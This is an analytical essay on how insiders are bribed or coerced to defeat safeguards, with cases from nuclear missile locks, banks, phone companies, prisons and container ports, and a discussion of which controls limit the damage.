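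The figures cannot give a compromise rate for insiders, because the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* groups incidents by intent, not by who was responsible. A van driver who sells a radiation source and a stranger who steals the van may fall in the same group. A rate would also require a count of the people with access, and there is none. The agency estimates that 20 million shipments take place each year. If that was true throughout the 33 years, about 400 thefts in transit would be less than one per million shipments. But this rate covers only reported thefts, and nobody knows how many of the thieves were insiders.

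Reporting is also voluntary, and the omissions aren't random. When Potter and Sokova checked in 2002, six of their 18 incidents were missing from the database, including Luch. The missing incidents included four of the six whose origin they could give with confidence, so the database was weakest on the cases that reveal most about who steals. They also had doubts about a case that Russia had reported, a seizure of 3 kg of HEU in St Petersburg, because no prosecution seems to have followed. Some Russian analysts suspected that officials had invented or altered the case to have something to report. Senior officials in Moscow gave different totals. In 1999 one spoke of 52 thefts of nuclear material, and in 2000 another spoke of at least 23 attempts over ten years.

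Even the trend is unreliable. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older events. (How far one can correct for cases that nobody detects or reports is a question for the whole range of safeguards, not only nuclear ones.)

### Eight zeros

Smirnov and the two saboteurs acted against their employers, but in the case of America's Minuteman nuclear missiles, the employer itself may have disabled a safeguard. Two-person crews control these missiles from underground bunkers. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered extra safeguards against unauthorised launch. The Minuteman was given a coded lock that prevented the crew from launching a missile until they had enabled it with an eight-digit code.

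Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, said that the code for the missiles' launch lock was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. According to Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, chose the zeros to get round the lock because it worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the lock delaying an authorised one. Crews following the launch checklist had to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero.

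The Air Force denies this. It told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported. (MM ICBM stands for Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile.)

Blair (2015) replied with documents. A 1973 technical manual instructed crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That alone proves little, since the real code for a nuclear war could have been different. But he also found that the launch checklist of the time had no step for entering a code, and a crew member simply turned a switch. Unlock codes were first mentioned in the revised manual of March 1978, after new panels had arrived.

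Blair's best evidence is Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which describes a programme to end the bunkers' "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from them. From then on, crews would receive the code only as part of a launch order. If Blair quotes the history correctly, the code had previously been inside the bunkers, so the lock could not have stopped the crews it was meant to stop, whether or not the Air Force is right about the digits.

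Even with the zeros, a launch required verified orders and the simultaneous turning of keys, according to HuffPost, so one rogue officer could not start a war. But Blair says crew members routinely broke the two-person rule by sleeping on duty, which weakened this protection. He attributes the 1977 change to this habit and to a wish to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews working more shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap, and it needed a working lock to compensate for having only one officer awake.

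There is no sign of bribery or threats in this. If the officers did neutralise the lock, they thought they were doing their job. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told Blair in January 2004 that he had personally made sure the missiles had locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara asked who the hell had authorised that.

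## How have bank and phone-company staff been bribed or forced to open locks?

A company can usually work out what a corrupt employee cost it, and investigators sometimes learn what the employee received. Dividing the loss by the bribe gives a rough idea of how much a safeguard depends on the honesty of the people who run it. The figures below are uneven, and one of the bribes is only a guess based on an employee's unexplained wealth.

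### Guarantees missing from the ledger

Suppose a jeweller in Mumbai wants to import pearls worth $1 million and borrow the money abroad, where interest rates are lower. The foreign bank wants a guarantee, so the jeweller's own bank sends it a letter of undertaking, a promise to repay the loan if he doesn't. Westminster Magistrates' Court's *The Government of India V Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022) describes the procedure at Punjab National Bank (PNB), which the Indian government mostly owns. The jeweller had to supply invoices and shipping papers and, if he had no credit limit, deposit 110 per cent of the sum. Once the branch head approved, staff sent the promise over SWIFT, the network banks use for payment messages, and entered it in PNB's ledger so that the bank knew what it might owe.

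Firstpost points out that the message and the ledger entry used separate, unconnected computer systems, so a message could be sent without a ledger entry. PNB relied on staff to catch this. One official was supposed to type each message, another to check it and another to authorise it, and someone had to check a daily list of messages against the ledger.

Indian prosecutors allege that these checks failed at one Mumbai branch between 2011 and 2017, to the benefit of the jeweller Nirav Modi. *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025), from the Special CBI (Central Bureau of Investigation) Court, Greater Mumbai, sets out their case. The prosecutors say officials issued 1,214 letters worth about $3.73 billion in that period without credit limits, full deposits or ledger entries. Bank witnesses blamed Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, and Manoj Kharat, a junior operator.

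Accounts differ on how one employee's check on another failed. A CBI source told The Wire that Modi's staff logged into SWIFT themselves with passwords belonging to Shetty and other officials, which would mean the system didn't verify who was using the passwords. Kharat's uncle told a Reuters reporter, in a story carried by Daily Times, that his nephew had only followed orders, which would mean a second person was present but didn't feel able to refuse his boss. The computer would have recorded a properly checked message in both cases.

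The paper records were also missing. An employee of Modi's group told investigators that he delivered the original documents to Shetty and took them back four to seven days later.

The firms used new letters to repay loans taken out on old ones. Such a scheme looks healthy while it lasts because every foreign bank is repaid on time. The $3.73 billion is therefore the value of all the letters, not the loss. PNB lost money on the last 150 letters, worth 65 billion rupees (about $1.02 billion), which Shetty issued between February and May 2017.

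He retired on 31 May. The following January the firms asked for more letters, and a manager who had not been part of the arrangement told a colleague to demand a full deposit. The firms replied that they had used the facility for years. Meanwhile, staff noticed that eight of Shetty's letters were about to fall due and that none were in the ledger.

In August 2016 India's central bank warned PNB and other banks about a similar fraud at another state-owned bank and suggested linking SWIFT to their ledgers. PNB's IT department decided to wait for a software upgrade, and the chief executive agreed. When the central bank sent a questionnaire that October, PNB wrongly replied that no payment message could go out without a ledger entry. The branch's auditors had reported no problems. In September 2025 the Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai, discharged one former executive director, finding no sign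 that he had profited or conspired.

Modi denies fraud, and his lawyers argued in London that PNB's senior managers knew about the lending and approved of it. The English judge called that claim "inherently implausible", but he had to decide only whether there was a case to answer. In March 2026 a higher court refused to reopen Modi's extradition appeal, according to Three Raymond Buildings (2026), the chambers whose barristers acted for India.

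The size of the bribe is the least certain figure in the case. NDTV reported an alleged payment to Shetty of 10.8 million rupees, but it came from a broker working for another jeweller, Mehul Choksi, so it can't be compared with the loss on Modi's letters. A separate case about Shetty's wealth gives a better estimate, though still a poor one. According to The Indian Express' *Assets 577% above income*, investigators valued assets belonging to him and his wife at 42.8 million rupees, against known income of 7.4 million. If the whole difference was bribes from Modi, PNB lost about 1,800 rupees for every rupee Shetty received. The couple dispute part of the valuation. Shetty may also have hidden money elsewhere or shared it with colleagues, as the CBI source claimed.

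The Quint reported that after the fraud came to light, PNB stopped clerks from starting SWIFT messages and capped the amount each rank of officer could send. Head office also told branches that every message must be created, verified and authorised. Firstpost thought a similar rule was already in force. The caps look more useful, because they still limit the damage when several officials share their passwords.

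### Two million phones

The American phone company AT&T used to sell phones below cost or on instalments, with a software lock that kept each phone on its network until the customer had paid. Call-centre staff could release the lock for customers who qualified. In the summer of 2012 Muhammad Fahd, a Pakistani citizen using a false name, contacted one of these employees on Facebook and offered large sums for unlocking phones that didn't qualify. He also asked the employee to recruit colleagues. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* reports that the employees hid the payments by each setting up a fake business with its own bank account and writing an invoice for every deposit.

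In spring 2013 AT&T brought in a new system that made it harder for bribed employees to unlock phones. According to The Record, the employees Fahd had bribed also left or were fired around that time. In a case of displacement, he then hired a programmer to write software that could unlock phones remotely, and paid insiders to install it on AT&T's computers. They also gave him details of AT&T's procedures and planted programs that captured their colleagues' passwords. The software let him unlock phones from Pakistan, in larger numbers than before, without an employee's help with the unlocking itself.

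The scheme lasted seven years and released 1,900,033 phones. AT&T put its loss at $201.5 million in payments that customers never completed. A judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison. iDrop News' *AT&T Loses $200 Million from Employees Adhering to Bribes* gives the total bribes as $1 million, which would be about 53 cents a phone and 0.5% of AT&T's loss. The site is a small trade publication, but its figure is plausible. The difference between AT&T's loss and the sum Fahd has to repay suggests that courts ordered the bribed employees to repay about $877,000.

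### A login for 15,000 reais

C&M Software connected Brazilian banks and payment firms to the central bank's payment system. In July 2025 police in São Paulo arrested one of its employees, João Nazareno Roque, who had recently moved into a junior programming job. Pati and Hessel (2025) reported that he confessed to taking 15,000 reais (about $2,700) for his login and password, and said he had never met the criminals in person. According to CyberInsider, he received 5,000 reais for the credentials and then 10,000 for further technical work for the thieves.

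Estimates of how much the thieves took range from 400 million to 3 billion reais, according to LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America. The central bank's preliminary figure was 800 million. BMP, one of the firms affected, told police that it alone had lost 541 million. It had earlier been reported to have recovered 160 million. The central bank's figure is about 53,000 times the bribe, and even the lowest estimate is about 27,000 times the bribe.

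One junior employee's login could do so much damage because many institutions sent their payments through C&M. The company says the attack exploited valid credentials, not a flaw in its software. BTW Media objects that this, even if true, doesn't explain why the payments weren't stopped. It also reports that the central bank now lists C&M as being in "orderly wind-down".

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed its customer-support agents overseas. Weiss and Roberts (2025) put the number of affected customers in the tens of thousands. According to Claims Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025), the agents copied names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents. The criminals planned to call customers, pose as Coinbase and persuade them to hand over their money.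 They also demanded a $20 million ransom, which Coinbase refused to pay.

Support agents are easy to approach with a bribe, and companies can't easily do without them. They must see customers' records to answer questions, they often work for a contractor in another country, and there are a lot of them. *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Coinbase had noticed some support agents opening records without authorisation and dismissed them. This happened months before the ransom demand, but dismissing the agents couldn't bring the data back. The company expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on repairs and compensation, according to Fortune (2025).

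| Case | Bribe | Loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNB (alleged) | 35 million rupees at most, from unexplained wealth | 65 billion rupees | about 1,800 |
| AT&T | about $1 million | $201.5 million | about 200 |
| C&M Software | 15,000 reais | about 800 million reais | about 53,000 |
| Coinbase | not known | $180–400 million expected | not known |

These bribes are atypical because each case became news for the size of the loss. A clerk who takes $500 to let through a $2,000 fraud seldom makes the papers. Surveys of workplace fraud give a less skewed sample. The ratio also overstates the briber's profit, since AT&T's loss was unpaid instalments, while Fahd earned only what people paid to have a phone unlocked.

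Still, even a ratio of 200 suggests that employers can't prevent bribery just by paying better. C&M's attackers could have offered Roque a hundred times as much and kept nearly all their haul. Limiting how much money one login can send would have been a better defence, since it reduces what the login is worth to a thief.

### When the family is held hostage

A key-holder who turns down a bribe may still give in to a threat. In a tiger kidnapping, a gang takes a key-holder's family hostage and makes the key-holder fetch the money. The crime is named after the way a tiger stalks its prey, because the gang first watches its victims to learn where they live and when they go to work. The key-holder walks past the guards alone, with a valid pass, while the family is held miles away.

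The Northern Bank in Belfast kept its cash in a vault that needed two officials to open it. On the evening of Sunday 19 December 2004, armed men went to both officials' homes. One group stayed with Chris Ward's family, and another took away the wife of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. The next day the two men went to work as usual and told nobody. Early that evening Ward walked out with about £1 million in a sports bag and handed it over in the street, apparently as a test. Nobody reacted, and the gang then sent a van to the bank, which the officials loaded with crates of banknotes. The van came back for a second load. The robbers got away with £26.5 million.

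Two-person control meant the gang had to seize two households instead of one, and they evidently thought £26.5 million justified the extra men and planning. The rule protects better against bribery, because someone who offers a colleague a share of a bribe risks being reported. When both key-holders' families are hostages, each has a strong reason to keep quiet, for the other's sake as well as their own. A third key-holder would have forced the gang to seize a third household, but would not have given any of the three a reason to speak up.

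The police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied it. They also charged Ward with taking part. The case collapsed in 2008 and he was acquitted, and no one has been convicted of the robbery itself. From outside, a coerced official looks the same as a corrupt one, so employers have good reason to decide in advance how they will treat staff who obey a kidnapper. The bank later withdrew its own notes and reissued them in new colours, which made that part of the haul much harder to spend.

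Fourteen months later, a gang needed only one key-holder to rob a cash depot run by the security company Securitas in Tonbridge, Kent. On 21 February 2006, men dressed as police officers stopped the car of the depot's manager, Colin Dixon. Others went to his home, told his wife he had been in an accident, and drove her and their young son away. In the early hours the gang took Dixon to the depot, where a colleague in the control room let him in with a man in police uniform. The robbers tied up 14 staff and took £53 million, leaving more than £150 million because their lorry was full.

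Other people on duty at the depot could in principle have kept the door shut, but a manager accompanied by a policeman didn't look like a threat. The gang also had inside help from Emir Hysenaj, an agency worker who had filmed the depot's interior with a hidden camera. A jury convicted him and four other men in January 2008.

More recently, kidnappers have targeted people who hold cryptocurrency. Anyone who knows the secret key to a digital wallet can empty it in minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. In January 2025 a gang seized David Balland, a co-founder of the French wallet maker Ledger, and his partner. The kidnappers cut off one of Balland's fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency before police freed the couple. That May, masked men in Paris tried to drag the daughter of another crypto executive into a van in daylight, and passers-by helped fight them off. Addresses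 and account data like those the Coinbase agents copied would help kidnappers choose victims.

### Locks that nobody present can open

A time lock holds a vault's bolts shut until a set hour, even if someone enters the right combination, so an employee who is threatened cannot open the vault early. American banks began fitting time locks in the 1870s, when burglars were breaking into cashiers' homes at night to force the combination out of them. In January 1876 masked men broke into the home of John Whittelsey, cashier of the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts, and tortured him for the combination. They stole more than $1 million in cash and securities from the bank's vault, which had no time lock.

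Entering the code on a time-delay lock starts a countdown, perhaps of 15 minutes, and the door opens only when it ends. This suits places that need access to their cash during the day, and it can deter armed robbers because few want to stay in a bank that long.

A lock that makes kidnappers wait lowers their chance of success. If there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that a neighbour or relative notices something and calls the police, a gang that needs one hour succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the lock makes it wait 12 hours, the chance falls to 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. (The 5 per cent is invented, and a careful gang would face a lower risk.) The gang must also feed and guard its hostages all that time.

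But a gang may wait for a time lock to open. The Northern Bank robbers held the officials' families overnight and got the money at the end of an ordinary working day, when the officials had a normal reason to be in the vault. A time lock alone would have done little to stop that. If anything, it gives robbers a reason to take hostages, because holding them keeps a key-holder obedient until the lock opens.

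Transfer limits and remote approval work better against this kind of coercion. A bank can cap the cash that leaves a building in one day, or require a release from a control room in another city, where staff first check that the request is expected, so that a gang would have to coerce someone it can't identify. Such rules are easy to neglect. In February 2009 a junior employee of the Bank of Ireland in Dublin took €7.6 million out of the bank while a gang held his girlfriend and members of her family hostage. Ireland's justice minister complained that the agreed procedures had not been followed.

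A duress signal lets the victim raise the alarm while appearing to obey. It is usually a second code, such as the normal one with the last digit changed, which opens the lock and silently alerts the police. This helps in a hold-up at the counter, but in a tiger kidnapping the victim may be too frightened to use it, since the kidnappers could kill a hostage if they saw the police. The Northern Bank officials had a whole working day to signal and didn't. Staff are more likely to signal if they trust the police to respond out of sight, for instance by following the van.

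Cryptocurrency owners can copy most of these measures. Some wallets need several keys kept in different places, some delay large payments, and some open a decoy account with a small balance when the owner enters a duress code. But it is hard to prove to a kidnapper that such measures are in place. A bank can post a notice on its door saying that staff cannot open the safe, which a robber reads before deciding whether to go ahead. A kidnapped owner who says that his key is in a vault abroad may be telling the truth, but a liar would say the same. Decoy accounts make the problem worse because kidnappers know that they exist.

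There is little evidence that any of this reduced attacks, and the best of it concerns robbery in general. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Gerry McGrath studied betting shops in the Australian state of Victoria, which limited the cash in their drawers and fitted time locks to their safes. Robberies fell substantially, but the shops made several changes together, so it is unclear how much the locks contributed. In nineteenth-century America, night attacks on cashiers seem to have become rarer as time locks spread, while robbers moved to daytime hold-ups, but much of the support for this claim comes from lock makers, who stood to profit from it.

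The before-and-after comparison is even harder for tiger kidnapping. British and Irish law has no separate offence for it, so the cases are spread across robbery, kidnapping and false imprisonment, and banks don't advertise which branches have which locks. A fall in recent years would also be hard to attribute to locks, because people are using less cash.

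## How does contraband get past prison security?

Prisoners see the same staff every day for months or years and can learn which of them are lonely, careless or short of money, whereas criminals who want a bank employee's help have to find one and make contact. Prison staff go home every evening and come back through the gate the next day, so they can carry in phones, drugs and tools.

### What the gate can detect

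At a typical prison gate, people walk through a metal detector while an X-ray machine checks their bags. Officers may also pat them down or use a dog trained to smell drugs. A metal detector can find a phone or a blade but not a bag of pills. An X-ray body scanner can show a swallowed package, but each scan gives a small dose of radiation, which is one reason not to scan staff every working day. Prisons in England and Wales use these scanners on prisoners, while staff and visitors at the higher-risk prisons go through metal detectors, bag checks and searches instead.

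Prisons vary in their rules for searching staff and in the effort they put into them. In 2016 the US Justice Department's inspector general found that federal prisons still had no effective, comprehensive policy for staff searches. Maryland did have a rule. *Special Joint Commission on Public Safety and Security* (Cherry, Eastwood and colleagues, 2013) reports the corrections department's assurance that everyone entering a state prison, including officers, had to pass a metal detector and a thorough pat-down. A union representing prison staff replied that the procedures weren't uniform. The commission, a group of state legislators, asked only for an evaluation of body scanners. The corrections secretary, Gary Maynard, called the scanners "a privacy issue", according to the radio station WFDD.

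Some prisons also try to make smuggled phones useless. US law has long barred state prisons from jamming phone signals, though in September 2025 the federal communications regulator proposed allowing it. Maryland instead bought a "managed access" system, which connects calls only from authorised numbers. It cost about $3.9 million a year at the Baltimore City Detention Center and $2 million at a neighbouring jail, the Metropolitan Transition Center. Cherry and colleagues thought it very effective at the Transition Center, because prisoners there were queuing for the payphones.

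Eight years later, prosecutors alleged that officers at the same jail were taking bribes to bring in contraband, including phones (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Four Defendants Face Federal Indictment in Alleged Racketeering Conspiracy to Smuggle Contraband*). A phone that couldn't make calls would presumably have been worth little, so prisoners may have found a way around the system.

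### How a gang recruited officers in Baltimore

The Baltimore City Detention Center held between 2,400 and 3,000 people, most of them awaiting trial, and employed just over 700 staff. Its dominant gang was the Black Guerilla Family. In April 2013 federal prosecutors charged 25 people, including 13 officers, with running the gang's business inside the jail and connected buildings. By November they had charged 44, including 27 officers. Courts convicted 40 of the 44, including 24 officers. A jury acquitted the other three officers, and one defendant died.

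The gang's leader in the jail, Tavon White, had sexual relationships with four officers, all of whom became pregnant by him. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *13 Correctional Officers Among 25 Alleged BGF Gang Members And Associates Indicted* (2013) alleges that he gave one of them a diamond ring and three of them luxury cars. Other officers received cash, gifts or a share of the profits. The gang told its members to look for officers with low self-esteem, according to Correctional News' *Thirteen Corrections Officers Indicted for Racketeering with Gang* (2013). A contract worker in the jail kitchen smuggled drugs partly for payment and partly to repay White.

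Officers hid the goods in their shoes, under their clothes, inside their bodies or in sandwiches, and walked in through the main entrances. *Two Correctional Officers, Two Inmates And A Jail Contract Employee Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, describes the trial evidence against Ashley Newton, an officer who brought in pills for one prisoner almost daily. She also opened cell doors for gang members, who at least once beat the man inside.

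Fear probably helped keep people quiet. White boasted to one officer that his followers would hit or kill anyone he named, police included. An officer who heard such talk had good reason not to report a colleague. The gang also extorted protection money from other prisoners, often through their relatives. In their announcements about the gang, however, prosecutors don't describe any officer who smuggled because of a threat.

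The gang also knew when to expect searches. Investigators intercepted calls on 21 December 2012 and 6 January 2013 in which officers warned White. After the second, he said he would phone the other prisoners. In February 2013, Maynard and a few senior staff secretly arranged for 30 trusted officers from outside Baltimore to join federal agents in a surprise search. This time the searchers found important evidence.

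Officers thought they were unlikely to lose their jobs even if caught, according to *19 New Defendants, Including 14 Correctional Officers, Indicted For Federal Racketeering* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland). State law gave them some reason to think so, because bringing contraband to a prisoner was generally a misdemeanour and the department could suspend an officer without pay only over a felony charge. The commission recommended changing this.

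### What a smuggled ounce was worth

According to evidence at the trial, Joseph Young, a senior gang member, told another prisoner to buy marijuana at $350 an ounce and pack it into one-gram bags, which would sell for $50 each inside the jail. An ounce fills 28 bags, which would bring in $1,400, so Young expected a profit of $1,050. It is unclear whether the $350 included a payment to the officer who carried the marijuana. Correctional News puts White's profit at about $16,000 in a "slow month".

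In a later case at another Baltimore jail, an officer admitted taking four bribes totaling $1,980 in early 2019, or about $495 each, according to the Justice Department. For comparison, Good Morning America reported that Gene Palmer, an officer with 27 years' service at Clinton Correctional Facility in New York State, was earning $72,644 a year in 2015, or about $1,400 a week. A $495 bribe would have been roughly a third of his weekly pay, and a larger share for a new recruit on a lower salary. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different facilities and years.

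In the bank and phone-company cases, the bribers could have paid many times more and still made a large profit. Young's margin was much thinner, and paying an officer more than $1,050 to bring in a single ounce would have meant a loss. But five ounces carried in a lunch bag would yield a profit of $5,250 before the bribe, nearly four weeks of Palmer's pay. Even an imperfect search might therefore help if it limited officers to what they could fit in a shoe.

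### Paintings for hacksaw blades at Clinton

In June 2015 two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton, a maximum-security prison near the Canadian border, through holes they had cut in the back walls of their cells. Palmer and Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who worked in the prison tailor shop, helped them, seemingly for little money.

Mitchell began by sending messages to Matt's daughter about his paintings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's account of her confession. In November she asked Matt to paint her children as an anniversary present for her husband, and agreed to buy him boxing gloves in return. He gave her a prison-approved catalogue to order from. He also asked for two pairs of glasses with lights, saying that he and Sweat wanted to paint at night. Later she smuggled in hacksaw blades. According to the television station KREM, she also agreed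 to drive the getaway car in a plan that involved killing her husband, but backed out.

Palmer also accepted paintings and information about what other prisoners were doing, and in exchange he supplied paint and brushes. On four occasions over eight months he gave Sweat pliers and a screwdriver, according to his statement in the Southeast Missourian. He let Sweat on to the catwalk behind the cells to change the wiring, which made cooking easier, and called this "a favor". A week before the escape he delivered a pound of frozen ground beef from Mitchell to Matt, apparently without knowing that she had hidden blades in it.

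In gradual recruitment like this, each favour makes the next one harder to refuse. If Mitchell had refused to contact Matt's daughter, she would have lost nothing. By the time he wanted blades, he could have reported her for the messages and the glasses, and she might have lost her job over those alone. Each request was also only a little worse than the one before. Staff can still get out by confessing, but they risk more by doing so after each favour, so a prison that dismisses people for a first small breach gives them a reason to hide it.

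There may be a second reason, which doesn't involve blackmail. People seem to find it awkward to refuse someone they have already helped. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Later studies have mostly found smaller effects, and displaying a sign is very different from smuggling a hacksaw blade into a prison.

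The Clinton case may make the process look more inevitable than it is. Many prison staff have presumably done a prisoner a small favour and then stopped, but those cases don't lead to reports. Mitchell also had an interest in describing herself as having been led astray gradually.

### Four hundred missed chances

Gate screening and cell searches should have stopped the plan, even with two helpers. A year after the escape, New York's inspector general, Catherine Leahy Scott, reported that officers at the front gate had not screened employees on their way in, which allowed Mitchell to bring in her contraband, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016). On 21 March 2015 an officer recorded a search of Matt's cell, which was about 48 square feet, but the search missed a hole in the rear wall measuring 18½ by 14½ inches.

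Sweat spent 85 nights outside his cell, working in the tunnels under the prison (Lake Oconee Breeze, *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break, N.Y. inspector general's report blasts*, 2016). Officers should have made about five checks a night, more than 400 in total. The inspector general concluded that a single proper check would have foiled the escape.

If officers had done just one check in a hundred properly, at random, the chance of missing Sweat all 400 times would have been about 2 per cent (0.99⁴⁰⁰). So the same habits must have spoiled nearly every check, and the failures can't have been occasional lapses by people who usually did the job. More checks by the same staff would have achieved very little. There is no suggestion that Matt or Sweat bribed the officers on the night counts.

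The search for the two men took three weeks and cost the state $22.8 million in overtime, according to ABC7 New York's *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico*. Police shot Matt dead and captured Sweat. Mitchell was sentenced to up to seven years and Palmer to six months. Reforms followed, but in 2017 another civilian worker at Clinton had an improper relationship with a prisoner and brought in contraband. The public broadcaster BTPM (2018) reports that this prompted a new investigation by the inspector general.

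### Staff, visitors, mail and drones

Contraband can also get in without help from staff. A visitor can pass a package across the table, and a letter can arrive on paper soaked in a synthetic drug, which is why many prisons now photocopy or scan mail. Accomplices can throw parcels over the wall or fly them in by drone.

Drones have recently attracted more attention than any other smuggling route. The prison service for England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43 per cent more than the year before. It counts an incident when someone sees or recovers a drone, so the total includes flights that delivered nothing and omits any that nobody noticed.

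In January 2025 the chief inspector of prisons reported that prisoners at Manchester, a high-security prison, had used the heating elements from their kettles to burn holes in the windows so that they could take deliveries from drones. A drone pilot does not need to corrupt an officer, but the inspector also found that the prison had let its protective netting and cameras fall into disrepair, which weakened its defences much as a corrupt insider might have.

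Seizure counts don't reliably show how much contraband comes in by each route, because they also depend on how hard officers look. In an invented example, staff bring 600 packages into a prison in a year, visitors bring 200 and drones deliver 200. If officers catch 2 per cent of what staff carry, 25 per cent of what visitors carry and 30 per cent of the drone deliveries, they seize 12, 50 and 60 packages. Staff then account for about 10 per cent of the seizures but 60 per cent of the smuggling. The catch rate for staff is likely to be the lowest, because colleagues search them and, as in Baltimore, some know when a search is coming. Most phones and drugs found in cells also carry no sign of how they got there, and the officers who fill in the forms may prefer to blame visitors.

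Better evidence comes from what happens when a route is closed. Texas stopped prison visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and also tightened its rules on mail. A year later, reporters from The Marshall Project and The Texas Tribune found that drugs were still getting in. Staff are the obvious suspects because they still went in and out every day, but some of the drugs could have come over the fence in parcels.

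Prices would help show who brings in contraband. If marijuana in a jail still costs $50 a gram after visits stop, visitors can't have been bringing in much of it. If the price doubles when gate staff start searching officers properly, officers were probably smuggling it in. Prison investigators often learn these prices from informants and seized phones but rarely publish them.

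## How do traffickers buy passage through ports and customs?

A corrupt port worker can help to move several tonnes of cocaine at once, far more than a corrupt prison officer can carry into a prison, because the drugs travel in a shipping container that the worker may never have to touch. EU ports handle more than 90 million containers a year, and inspectors can physically check only 2 to 10 per cent of them. These figures come from a 2023 study by Europol (the EU's police agency) and the ports of Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg/Bremerhaven, as summarised in eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports*.

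Before a container arrives, customs receives a declaration of its contents, sender and recipient. Software gives the container a risk score based on details such as its route and the records of the companies involved, and officers scan or open the containers that look most suspicious. Once customs has cleared the container and someone has paid for the transport, the terminal can release it to a lorry driver. For years, drivers proved their right to collect a container with a PIN code that the shipping line had assigned to it.

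Traffickers can lower the risk of inspection by hiding drugs in a reputable importer's container without the importer's knowledge. They then have to retrieve the drugs before the importer opens the container.

### Several workers or one code

In the older method, called rip-on/rip-off, one team puts the drugs into a container at the port of departure and another takes them out at the port of arrival. Both teams need help from staff. *Funcionários do Porto de Salvador são condenados a 15 anos de prisão* (Novais, 2026) reports that a Brazilian federal court sentenced seven workers at the port of Salvador to between 13 and 18½ years in prison. Guards let the cocaine into the terminal, often by faking inspections. Technicians with access to restricted areas then put it into containers bound for Europe, which others had chosen using confidential cargo data.

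The technicians used containers that had already passed the scanner. According to *Vigilantes e técnicos* (Novais, 2026), the gang considered this stage the safest because customs had cleared the cargo to leave. The scanner may have worked perfectly, but its image showed the container before the technicians opened it.

At European ports, traffickers have traditionally had to corrupt a long chain of people, from crane operators to customs inspectors. The Maritime Executive's *Europol says corruption is enabling crime gangs to infiltrate ports* quotes Europol figures for 2023 showing that bribes could reach hundreds of thousands of euros. The highest went to crane operators, planners and staff who could look up information in the port's computers. The coordinator of an extraction team received 7 to 15 per cent of the load's value. Some teams hid inside another container, sometimes for days,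 until the shipment arrived.

In 2018 the authorities in Rotterdam noticed more reports of containers that had disappeared or turned up at the wrong address. Traffickers had found that their own driver could use the PIN code to pose as the importer's haulier and drive the whole container out through the gate. They needed only one insider who could see the code. According to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists that obtained court files and an internal Europol report, criminals paid between 20,000 and 300,000 euros for a code. European police believe that this fraud has brought at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Rotterdam and Antwerp since 2018.

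Even 300,000 euros is cheap. The News International's *UPS worker jailed for 12 years after smuggling £10m of cocaine* (2026) tells of a supervisor at a parcel depot in Essex who helped to bring in 290 kg of cocaine worth around £10 million, or about £34,000 a kilo. The World Customs Organization's *Infiltration of maritime cargo supply chains* (2025) lists 767 seizures of rip-on/rip-off loads in 2023 and 2024, with an average weight of about 490 kg. At the British price, such a load would be worth nearly £17 million, so a code would cost between roughly 0.1 and 1.5 per cent of its value. That is far less than the coordinator's share alone under the older method. (Police valuations of drugs tend to be generous, but the gap is wide enough to survive a large error.)

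Codes were also easy to find, since as many as 10,000 people could see them in some shipping companies. A briber needed only one of these people, whereas two-person control would have required two. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing to sell a code in a given year, the chance that at least one would agree would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

Traffickers still use the older method. The World Customs Organization judged that insiders in the shipping trade played some part in about 68 per cent of more than 2,600 drug seizures worldwide in 2023 and 2024, and in 41 per cent by weight. Four smuggling methods account for nearly all of the 68 per cent, so the analysts seem to have inferred insider involvement mainly from how traffickers moved or hid the drugs. That inference is sensible when someone has opened a container inside a guarded terminal, but it is weaker evidence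 than identifying a culprit. The figure could also be too low, because the other 32 per cent includes drugs packed among ordinary cargo, and traffickers may have relied on an insider to get some of those loads out of the port.

### A hacker and an office clerk

The fullest account of code fraud comes from the prosecution of Davy de Valk, a hacker from Rotterdam who offered his services to traffickers for 500,000 euros. He identified companies whose containers the port seldom scanned and recommended one of the containers for the drugs. When the container reached Rotterdam, he cancelled the real haulier's order and forged a new one so that the traffickers' driver could collect it.

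De Valk targeted the risk scoring as well as the release code. Customs scans few containers from companies with clean records, which makes those containers attractive to anyone who can see how often they are scanned. Adding some random inspections would make that information less useful, because even the cleanest company's containers might then be inspected.

One of the containers he recommended belonged to an importer of tropical plants, whom nobody accused of wrongdoing. In February 2020, police in Limón, Costa Rica, noticed during a routine check that the container's weight didn't match the declaration, and found 3.8 tonnes of cocaine among the plants. The check didn't depend on the importer's reputation or the release code.

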